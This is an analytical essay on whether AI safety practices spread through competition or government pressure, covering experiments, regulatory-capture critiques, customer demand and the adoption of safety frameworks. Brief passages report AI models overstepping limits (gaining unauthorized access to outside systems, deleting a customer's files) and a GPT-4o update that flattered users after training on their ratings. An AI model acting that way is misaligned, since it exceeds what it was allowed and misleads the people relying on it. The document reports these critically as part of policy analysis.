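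A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner or either player in a tie could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had been unsafe a third of the time had a 20% chance of losing everything.

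These rules give players a strong incentive to be slightly careless. In a nine-round race between two players who are always safe, each gets 59 points: half the prize plus one point a round. A player who makes a single unsafe move while the other stays safe wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that one move carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points. The advantage disappears if the other player does the same.

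Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups were unsafe about equally often. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. They later added a group with a 10% maximum risk, which differed from the other two in a simple comparison, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to a figure caption, the 10% group was unsafe less often, while the discussion describes less unsafe play at high risk.

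The paper's title is based on exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing their predictions fail. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest finding is that people tended to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had. In the fullest regression, for a player who had just chosen safely and was in an average position, the odds of choosing the unsafe option were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. In the preregistered analysis, the corresponding effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

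The evidence that falling behind makes players less safe is weaker. After a round in which both players were safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in the fullest model (*p* = 0.048). The effect was no longer significant when the player's first-round choice was left out of the model (*p* = 0.113). In simpler models that ignored how position and previous moves interact, a lead slightly increased the estimated odds of an unsafe choice. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to be unsafe again.

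The effect of falling behind is also hard to separate from a reaction to the opponent. Both players started level and had the same speeds for safe and unsafe development, so a player could fall behind only by being unsafe less often than the opponent. A player who then switched to unsafe development might have wanted to catch up, or might have been tired of being the only careful one. A real challenger is more often behind because it started later or has less money.

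The experiment had only two players and put the danger entirely on the person who took the risk, while a careless AI developer can also harm bystanders. Every participant had a rival, so the results can't show how people would have behaved without competition. The experiment therefore makes it plausible that carelessness leads to more carelessness, but it only slightly supports the idea that being behind makes people careless.

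The same habit of copying could help a careful leader. Players were more likely to switch to safe development if their opponent had been safe, which is roughly what supporters of leading by example hope for. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a small model in which players can start safe or unsafe and then copy their opponent. Starting safe did best when the maximum risk was 90%, but starting unsafe did better at 60%. If that holds more widely, a challenger will start out careful only when it faces a large risk itself.

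### The objection that leaders' rules protect leaders

A challenger may also reject the norms because it thinks they are unfair. In an October 2025 post, David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as the White House's AI "czar", accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. In the same post, Sacks called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

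Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder whose essay on his fears about AI had prompted the post, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Vice President JD Vance had raised a similar suspicion in Paris that February, saying that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, officials should ask whom the rules would benefit (quoted in Harrison, 2025, *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect*).

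A large company can gain by supporting a costly rule that hurts its smaller rivals more, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Suppose a testing rule costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. If the smaller company closes and its customers bring the larger one an extra $50 million in profit, the larger company is $30 million better off. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes this argument against Amodei's plan to slow frontier development, predicting that heavy regulation would strangle new companies that lack the leaders' money.

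The calculation shows only that a leader could profit from a rule. The tests might still prevent a disaster, because whether a rule makes or loses money for the leader doesn't determine whether it is useful. To answer the accusation well, the rule's defenders have to show what danger it reduces and whether a cheaper rule would reduce that danger as much.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting a few dominant American companies write them. He made this argument in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published in September 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing, and described the proposed cooperation as "a cartel by any other name".

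Gomez supports this with the history of credit ratings. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three rating firms an official status without publishing how others could earn it, and twenty-five years later there were still only three. The companies whose securities they graded paid their fees, and the firms later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. This is a good warning about the risks of letting AI developers pay their evaluators and of restricting who can become one. It also shows that a protected group can set standards too low, which would harm the public as well as new competitors.

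Gomez's second example is Europe's 1985 antitrust exemption for car manufacturers, who had argued that they needed control over who sold and serviced their cars because cars were complicated and safety-critical. An AI leader could similarly present a rule that ties customers to its products as a precaution.

People with no AI company of their own raise the same objection. Max von Thun directs European work at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. In *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate* (2023), he noted Amazon's plan to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which agreed in return to use Amazon's cloud services and chips. Three years later, he told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the leaders' views about safety are "very genuinely held". But he thinks cheaper competitors threaten the leaders' companies, and he opposes letting the leaders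 "basically form a safety cartel".

In *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Ramos welcomes the call to slow down but argues that companies selling AI should not be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts. She also asks who would choose the evaluators that Amodei wants to place inside developers.

An agreement among the leaders to slow down also poses a legal problem, because US antitrust law could treat it as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation, according to the law firm Holland & Knight in *AI Pacing Agreements*. The law deliberately makes such deals difficult because customers normally lose from them. When Amodei asked the government to loosen these restrictions for safety work, Gomez said the request should raise red flags, Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*. He wanted the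 public and governments to find the solutions, in consultation with industry.

That position is compatible with strict rules. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) grants that it is natural to suspect a "cosy cartel", but points out that governments rightly regulate banking, drug manufacture and nuclear energy, which can also do enormous damage. The case against letting companies police their own agreement is much stronger than the case against a public law that applies the same tests to all of them.

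The critics have interests too. Sacks invests in technology companies, and Cohere sells to customers who worry about depending on American developers. A challenger that would have to spend $20 million on tests has as much reason to call them unnecessary as a leader has to call them essential. The essay *Reverse Regulatory Capture* recommends being equally skeptical of companies that lobby for regulation and companies that lobby against it.

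### Exempting smaller or weaker developers

Amodei replies that safety rules can be written to help challengers. In a post on X answering the investor Gavin Baker, he says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. His main example is California's SB 53, which he says exempts companies below a threshold of $500 million. The law still requires some things of smaller developers that train models with enough computing power, including reporting serious incidents. He also favors stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones, and wants any slowdown to apply to the very best models while others catch up.

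Exempting small companies is a good answer to the worry about startups. In the earlier example, an exemption would save the company with $100 million in revenue $20 million, and the leader would pay for its own tests without losing a competitor. But the exemption would not help a challenger such as Meta, which is far above any threshold meant for small companies. Such a company can easily afford the tests, so its complaint would have to be about delay or who wrote the rules.

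Company size is also a poor measure of danger. A small developer could publish a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, and low sales would not limit the harm. Rules based on a model's capabilities match the danger better, but they can work in two different ways.

If the strictest rules apply only to the best current models, challengers can catch up without following them. But by Mozilla's estimate, an exempt developer might reach the same worrying capability about four months after a leader. If the leaders had better models by then, the challenger's model would still escape the strictest rules. If the rules instead apply to every model above a fixed level of capability, they cover the challenger's model too, but the challenger faces the full cost of compliance just as it becomes a serious competitor. A fixed level makes more sense for catastrophic risks, because a dangerous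 model doesn't become safe when somebody builds a better one. Public funding for the tests could reduce the burden on smaller companies.

Exemptions also do not address Gomez's main objection, since a company can be exempt from a rule and still resent that its competitors wrote it. Von Thun prefers the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate and secure those models, test them against attacks, and report serious incidents. Companies lobbied over that law too, but under it a challenger can accept safety duties without accepting the leaders' authority to set them.

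### Why a challenger might comply anyway

A challenger that wants business customers may need safety practices to win them. Cohere's CEO, Aidan Gomez, welcomed early government attention to AI in a 2023 Axios interview, *Cohere CEO good regulation will make for better business*, shortly after Cohere signed the White House's voluntary commitments on responsible AI. Cohere sells to banks, telecommunications networks and defense ministries, whose managers have to justify their choice of supplier. A recognized test or standard is more useful to a newcomer than to a famous company because the newcomer has no long record of operating without incidents.

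Governments can strengthen this pressure through procurement. The Irish Examiner's *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI* puts public purchasing at roughly 13% of GDP in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. AI is a small part of that, but officials can require safety tests before they deploy a high-risk system and exclude suppliers that refuse. A challenger that wants a single large contract may then test a model it also sells to other customers.

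But what these buyers want may differ from what protects the public. *Inside Cohere's $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (Observer, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest systems, and Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for all users until the department lifted the controls. Cohere, which lets customers run its models on their own computers, then received a "huge number" of inquiries. The people inquiring wanted a system that no outsider could read or switch off. Such a system protects a hospital from losing its AI overnight, but it makes it harder for the developer to notice misuse or withdraw a faulty model.

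Insurance could push a challenger in the same direction. A bank might refuse to buy from a developer without liability cover, and an insurer can't judge a new company by its past claims. The insurer would have to ask about tests, security and outside audits instead, and could charge less to a developer that has them. The incentive is weaker for a company that gives its model away, since it may have no customer who insists on insurance.

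A challenger also needs skilled staff, some of whom may care about safety. Amodei tells of recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, and a newcomer that can't match the leaders' salaries could attract people the same way. But a challenger can also recruit people who think the leaders are too cautious by offering them fewer reviews and faster releases.

Anthropic entered the market as a challenger with a safety brand, and being more careful than the leader helped set it apart. A later entrant would find this harder, because it would have to exceed the practices the leaders have since adopted and prove to buyers and recruits that it had done so. The more careful the leaders become, the more this costs, and the more users a challenger can attract by being permissive instead.

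## Do buyers pay for safety?

A permissive developer can take customers from a careful one only if those customers dislike the precautions. Since 2025, ChatGPT's users, a government department and some of the world's largest banks have mostly rewarded precautions that protected them and resisted those that protected other people but put them at a disadvantage.

### The model that flattered its users

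OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update is a good example of customers disciplining a developer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

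The fault came partly from giving users what they liked. During one stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and trains it to give more answers like those that score well. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited flattery, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. A small group of users tried the update before release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery, and the company released the update based on the users' reaction.

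So customers' preferences helped create the flattery they later complained about. A person may enjoy one flattering answer and still dislike an assistant that praises everything. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its account, OpenAI mentioned complaints but no cancellations. Several journalists who wanted to write about the flattery had already contacted Willison, so bad publicity may have mattered as much as any fear of lost subscriptions.

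OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process and promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch, even when users seem happy. Its blocking tests had previously dealt mostly with malicious users. This improved its safety practices within days. But hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT each week, and they could see the flattery in ordinary conversation. Customers have less opportunity to notice most other dangers.

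### The dispute with the Defense Department

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for all lawful purposes, because those could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics said its agreement allowed a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of US citizens.

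The department wanted a supplier that would set fewer limits and found one almost immediately. This weakens the case for leading by example, which works only if rivals lose something by not following, whereas OpenAI won a contract. OpenAI may have kept some limits it would otherwise have dropped, but if the critics are right, Anthropic's refusal seems to have hurt Anthropic more than it helped the people it was meant to protect.

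App users, by contrast, pushed Claude to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the refusal. Some may have been rewarding Anthropic's stand on surveillance, which could affect them personally, while others may have been curious about an app in the news. Claude is free to download, and the chart doesn't show how many people kept using it or paid for it.

The downloads could still lead to sales. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic called individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. People who like Claude at home ask for it at work, and employers pay much more than individuals do.

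Those employers also had a reason to hesitate. Nolan reports that the prospectus warns of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute however the litigation ends, and says customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra contractual protection. A company that sells to the military might avoid a designated supplier even if its managers admire what the supplier did.

The courts had not settled the matter when Anthropic filed. In August, a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

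Anthropic could evidently afford the refusal. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* puts the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. But with growth that fast, total revenue would have risen even after a large loss of government business, so the increase doesn't establish that the refusal brought in as much money as it lost.

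### Safeguards that cost sales

Anthropic's biological safeguards inconvenience legitimate customers, and Amodei says rivals use the safeguards as a selling point against Anthropic. He has an interest in stressing his company's sacrifices, but the claim is believable because even an accurate filter can block far more harmless questions than dangerous ones. Suppose one biology question in 10,000 comes from somebody dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of those questions but wrongly blocks 1% of the others. Out of a million questions, it would block 95 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the blocked questions would be harmless.

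A biologist who asks 50 questions a day would get a false alarm every other day. She would never see the attack that the filter prevented, so a rival without the filter would look better to her. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% without missing more dangerous questions would remove most of her annoyance. Competition gives Anthropic a reason to work on that, but loosening the filter is an easier way to reduce false alarms.

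Anthropic's reversal on data retention is better documented. Many business customers had arrangements for AI developers to delete their prompts and the model's answers right away. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it insisted on keeping this data for 30 days. An attacker can split a cyberattack into harmless-looking requests across many sessions and accounts, and a system that checks each request alone and then discards it will miss the pattern. Anthropic's help page said the company would delete the data after 30 days unless its safety systems had flagged it or the law required otherwise.

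In its August risk report, Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would bring "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). OpenAI didn't follow, and instead previewed a system that would look for misuse without keeping customers' data. Meanwhile, Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Anthropic's new models, and banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt them, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). Anthropic dropped the rule less than three months after introducing it.

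Its replacement gives customers more control over their data but still monitors for misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system designed with over 100 businesses, in which customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Software searches the data for stolen passwords and for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. It sends any warning to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to look.

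A bank wants to know if somebody has stolen an employee's login, and it is well placed to act on the warning. The arrangement works less well if the customer's own staff are misusing the model, and an attack spread across several customers may be harder to notice when each holds its own records. But big banks are unlikely to plan cyberattacks, so the permanent loss of protection may be small. The temporary loss is clearer, because until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use its models with no data retention, weeks after calling retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

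In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before leaving in 2026, cites the reversal as a case of safety policy giving way to competition. Zarkesh is right about the pressure, but competition also led two developers to look for ways to detect misuse without keeping customers' confidential data. If either design works, monitoring will lose developers fewer sales, and other developers will have less reason to avoid it. The customers also cared about safety, in that they wanted their own data protected, but they were willing to give up some protection for the people an attacker might target.

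### What Anthropic told investors

People who buy Anthropic's shares and want it to spend more or less on safety can do little except sell them. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), says the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. A company that the founders organized will hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board.

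Anthropic's prospectus gives a commercial reason to invest in safety but also casts some doubt on it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned that failing to manage AI risks could damage its brand and results. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, describe a September draft in which Anthropic called the returns on its safety investments unclear. Safety work draws on the same limited funds as computing power and expensive researchers. In the draft, Anthropic also attributed customers' usage, and therefore revenue, to new models, and described frequent releases as inherent to staying at the frontier.

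In the same draft, Anthropic said it believed "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure AI. That is a prediction about buyers, whereas its statement linking new models to revenue describes its existing business. The draft gave no figure for safety spending, but Anthropic had said separately that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work.

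These statements call for caution because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, noted that long lists are common, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An admission that returns are unclear is therefore weak evidence that safety loses money. A warning about insurance is more informative. Nolan reports that, according to the prospectus, no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Askell and colleagues had warned of this problem.

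Investors had put $141.1 billion into Anthropic by the end of June 2026. That total doesn't measure how much they value its safety work, because each investment buys a share of the whole company, including its coding business.

### Safety or coding ability

Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) links that growth to Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. An investor page from InterCapital, a weaker source than audited accounts, says Claude Code's annualized revenue passed $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. The page puts Claude's share of businesses' AI coding work at 42% to 54%, against about 21% for OpenAI. It lists reliability for regulated industries, helped by published safety research, as a second selling point.

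Existing customers also greatly increased their spending. The Indian Express reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, which means that for every $100 a group of customers spent a year earlier, the same group, including those who left, now spent about $900. They probably spent more because they found much more work for better models, not because they had become much more worried about AI safety. Still, a company whose files Claude had deleted would have been slow to give it more work, so trust may have been necessary for the growth without being its main cause.

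Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from almost 150% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third, when revenue was $16.8 billion. The second-quarter rate is an estimate, because the third-quarter and first-half figures together imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* links the slowdown to unpopular Anthropic models and an impressive new one from OpenAI, and mentions the trouble over data retention. If that is right, customers responded mainly to capability, and a safeguard lost Anthropic some sales. But in July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems, so buyers who cared about safety had a reason to leave too.

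Anthropic's largest customers may value reliable code, but they don't seem to have chosen the company for its precautions against misuse. The New Republic reports that two businesses provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue and that observers widely believe them to be SpaceX and Microsoft. If so, one customer, SpaceX, owns the rival developer xAI, and the other, Microsoft, restricted its own use of Anthropic's models because of a safeguard.

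Amodei would dispute that buyers must choose between safety and ability, because he argues that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). That is surely right for a coding assistant. It is less clear whether customers also pay for precautions that don't improve the product, such as testing a model for knowledge of weapons.

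Anthropic could answer part of this question from its sales records. The retention rule affected businesses that needed their data deleted immediately much more than it affected others. If spending by the first group rose 10% that summer while spending by otherwise similar customers rose 40%, and the two groups had been growing at the same rate beforehand, the rule probably reduced the first group's growth by about 30 percentage points. Anthropic could also check what share of the people who installed Claude during the Pentagon dispute were still paying six months later, compared with people who joined in an ordinary week.

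A conjoint experiment could estimate how much buyers would pay for individual precautions. Researchers would show purchasing managers pairs of imaginary contracts that differed in price, coding performance and safeguards, and ask which they would sign. If managers were equally likely to choose a $100 contract without an outside safety audit and an otherwise identical $104 contract with one, the audit would be worth about 4% of the contract price to them.

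The experiment should measure what managers would pay for an audit of data security separately from what they would pay for an audit of safeguards against biological weapons. They might pay well for the first and nothing for the second. Anthropic could then truthfully say that buyers pay for safety, even though their spending did nothing to prevent an epidemic. People also overstate what they would pay when the money is hypothetical, so researchers should compare the answers with real bids, especially those in which a careful developer beat a cheaper or more capable rival.

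## Did safety practices spread, and did the copies match?

A developer may adopt a safety practice that no customer pays for, because a rival already has it or a government wants it. The best-documented case is the safety framework. Only Anthropic had one in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025. Amodei claimed at CFR in early 2025 that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months.

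### How the framework spread

The dates support him only in part.

| Developer | First safety framework | Months after Anthropic | Government event at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – | UK asks developers for their safety policies, September 2023 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | UK AI Safety Summit, November 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | Seoul AI summit, May 2024 |
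| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | Paris AI summit, February 2025 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | 17 and 23 | Paris summit, then EU duties for general-purpose AI from August 2025 |

OpenAI followed within a few months. Meta and xAI took almost a year and a half, and xAI had only a draft when Amodei spoke.

Anthropic had credited the idea to ARC Evals, now METR, which introduced it earlier in 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI could therefore also have taken it from ARC Evals rather than copying Anthropic.

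Governments got involved almost immediately. In September 2023 the UK's technology secretary asked leading developers to describe their safety policies in nine areas. The first area listed in the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) was "responsible capability scaling". The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* describes this as deciding in advance which risks to monitor, whom to notify, and how dangerous a model's abilities must be before the developer slows down or pauses. This is close to a definition of a safety framework. The request can't have prompted Anthropic's own policy, because Amodei had spent three months working on it and must have started before September.

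Six companies published their answers on 27 October. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues had 15 people score the answers against 42 practices the government recommended. Anthropic met 82% of them, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. OpenAI had one in progress and a new team to lead the work, Google DeepMind said it was preparing its approach, and Microsoft pointed to OpenAI's unfinished policy.

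Two of Anthropic's closest rivals were working on frameworks less than six weeks after Anthropic published its own. They may have been following Anthropic's example, but British officials had asked them for frameworks in the meantime, and either company may have started before Anthropic published.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks for severe risks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed ones, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta and xAI published theirs that month. Their promise to governments explains that timing better than Anthropic's example does, since Anthropic had published its framework 17 months earlier.

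Four more companies signed after Seoul, for a total of 20. By December 2025, 12 of them had published frameworks. IBM had summarized its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. The other six (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

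### What the copies contained

The twelve frameworks have similar outlines. METR found that all of them describe safeguards for models in use and some way of holding the company to its policy. Eleven cover protecting a model's parameters from theft, nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

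The details vary much more. The table compares the five developers' frameworks as of 2025. It uses METR's comparison and the ratings that Stelling, Murray and colleagues produced for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer | Dangers covered | Threshold | Required safeguards | Outside review | Conditions for stopping |
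|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Specific abilities, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons | Stronger security and release safeguards at each threshold | About once a year, of procedures only | Release and development |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | "High" and "Critical" levels for each danger | Before release at High, and during development at Critical | Some checks of security and safeguards, but no audit of compliance | Release and development |
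| Google DeepMind | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | "Critical Capability Levels" | Chosen to suit the risk | Possible outside advice, no promised audit | Release and development |
| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Depend on the level of risk | Possible outside advice, no promised audit | Release and development |
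| xAI | CBRN and cyber weapons, loss of control | Scores on tests that xAI "may utilize" | Security and release measures, few of them firm | Possible outside advice, no promised audit | Release only |

These differences could change which safeguards a model gets. A model that can automate much of AI research but can't help with weapons or hacking could cross a threshold at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the company's public commitments would then require stronger safeguards. The same model would cross no threshold under the Meta framework in the table.

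Stopping conditions also differ in firmness. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing, and usually leave the final decision to their executives. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that several leading developers have since loosened those conditions.

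### How independent raters scored them

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%. OpenAI got 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and the median for all twelve companies was 18%. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice.

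The "peer ceiling" calculated by Stelling and colleagues is a better measure of emulation. It combines the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied every one of these best practices would score 51%, almost three times the median. Copying has therefore been partial, even among companies that all have a framework.

The gap is widest in governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. OpenAI scored 90% for its safety advisory committee, while Anthropic, which has no such committee, scored 10%. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive responsible for its policy, while nine of the twelve companies scored zero. Neither practice requires a scientific breakthrough, and banks have long had equivalents of both. In risk analysis, the ceiling is only 28%. A company that wants a measurable definition of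 acceptable risk can't copy a rival's, because no rival has a good one.

The five frontier developers have also not copied some good ideas from other companies. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company outside that group has the best score. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for promising an annual outside audit of its compliance, though that score deserves some caution because SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies with weaker models may promise more because they are less likely to have to keep those promises. The scores cover only written commitments, so they would leave out good practices that a company keeps private and give credit for promises that it breaks.

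Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence on 37 indicators gathered up to 3 June. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). The earlier overall scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | SaferAI framework score, 2025 | Institute's framework grade, summer 2026 | Overall score, winter 2025 | Overall score, summer 2026 |
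|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No framework | D- | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 16% | D | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No framework | F | Not graded | 0.33 |

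The two sets of framework ratings are similar but not independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for that part of its index.

If companies were copying the leaders, the laggards should be catching up, but only Meta narrowed the gap. Between the two editions, the average overall score of the top three barely moved, from 2.35 to 2.32, while the average for the other five companies in both editions fell from 1.08 to 0.84. The period is short, and some of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the institute added a panelist and indicators on safety incidents and military use. xAI also didn't return the institute's survey for the second edition. Even so, it is hard to find a general race to the top in these scores.

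### Techniques that moved between developers

Similar technical methods are common in AI research, so it takes more than a resemblance to establish that one developer copied another.

Constitutional AI has the clearest record of adoption. Anthropic published the method in December 2022. A model corrects its own answers using a set of written principles and then trains on the corrections. A year later, Google, another frontier developer, credited the method in its Gemini technical report as a loose inspiration for part of its own safety training. Google used versions of its content policies as the principles.

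OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", published in December 2024, is a less certain case. OpenAI also trains a model on written safety rules, but teaches it to reason about them before it answers. Anthropic's work may have influenced this, but the idea was already circulating. DeepMind had used a list of rules to train a chatbot called Sparrow three months before Anthropic's paper appeared.

Classifiers, smaller models that screen a user's questions or the main model's answers, look more like parallel invention than copying. OpenAI offered developers a moderation classifier in 2022, and in December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, which can screen both. Anthropic published its "constitutional classifiers" in early 2025. Its contribution was to train them from written rules and test them heavily against people trying to get around them. Any company that sells a chatbot has reason to want a filter,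 so several would probably have built one without seeing anybody else's.

Anthropic was one of the developers that copied others on system cards. Researchers at Google proposed short "model cards" in 2018, and OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. In his remarks that November, Amodei listed model cards among the "present-day best practices" that Anthropic's policy required. Anthropic later adopted the name "system card" for its own, much longer reports. This history fits Amodei's broader view, that good practices can come from any developer, better than it fits the idea that one company raises the standards of the rest.

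### Competition or government pressure?

Competition and government pressure should have different effects on when developers adopted safety frameworks and what the frameworks contain. If developers copied Anthropic to win staff and customers, its closest competitors should have moved first, regardless of the political calendar, and copied whatever recruits and customers like. If governments were responsible, frameworks should have appeared around official deadlines, even at companies that hardly compete with Anthropic, and their contents should match what governments requested.

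Either competition for researchers or government pressure could explain OpenAI's early move, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic for the same researchers and had also just received the UK's request. Government pressure explains Meta and xAI much better, because both published at the Paris deadline. It also better explains G42 and Naver, a South Korean internet company, since few researchers are likely to be choosing between Naver and Anthropic.

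However, a deadline may only determine when a company publishes. Meta could have decided to write a framework because its rivals had one, then saved the announcement for the summit. Its rivals may also have influenced the promise it made in Seoul. Three leading developers were already publishing frameworks, so Meta would have found it awkward to tell governments that writing one was impractical. Anthropic's example may have made the Seoul commitments possible even if it didn't influence Meta directly.

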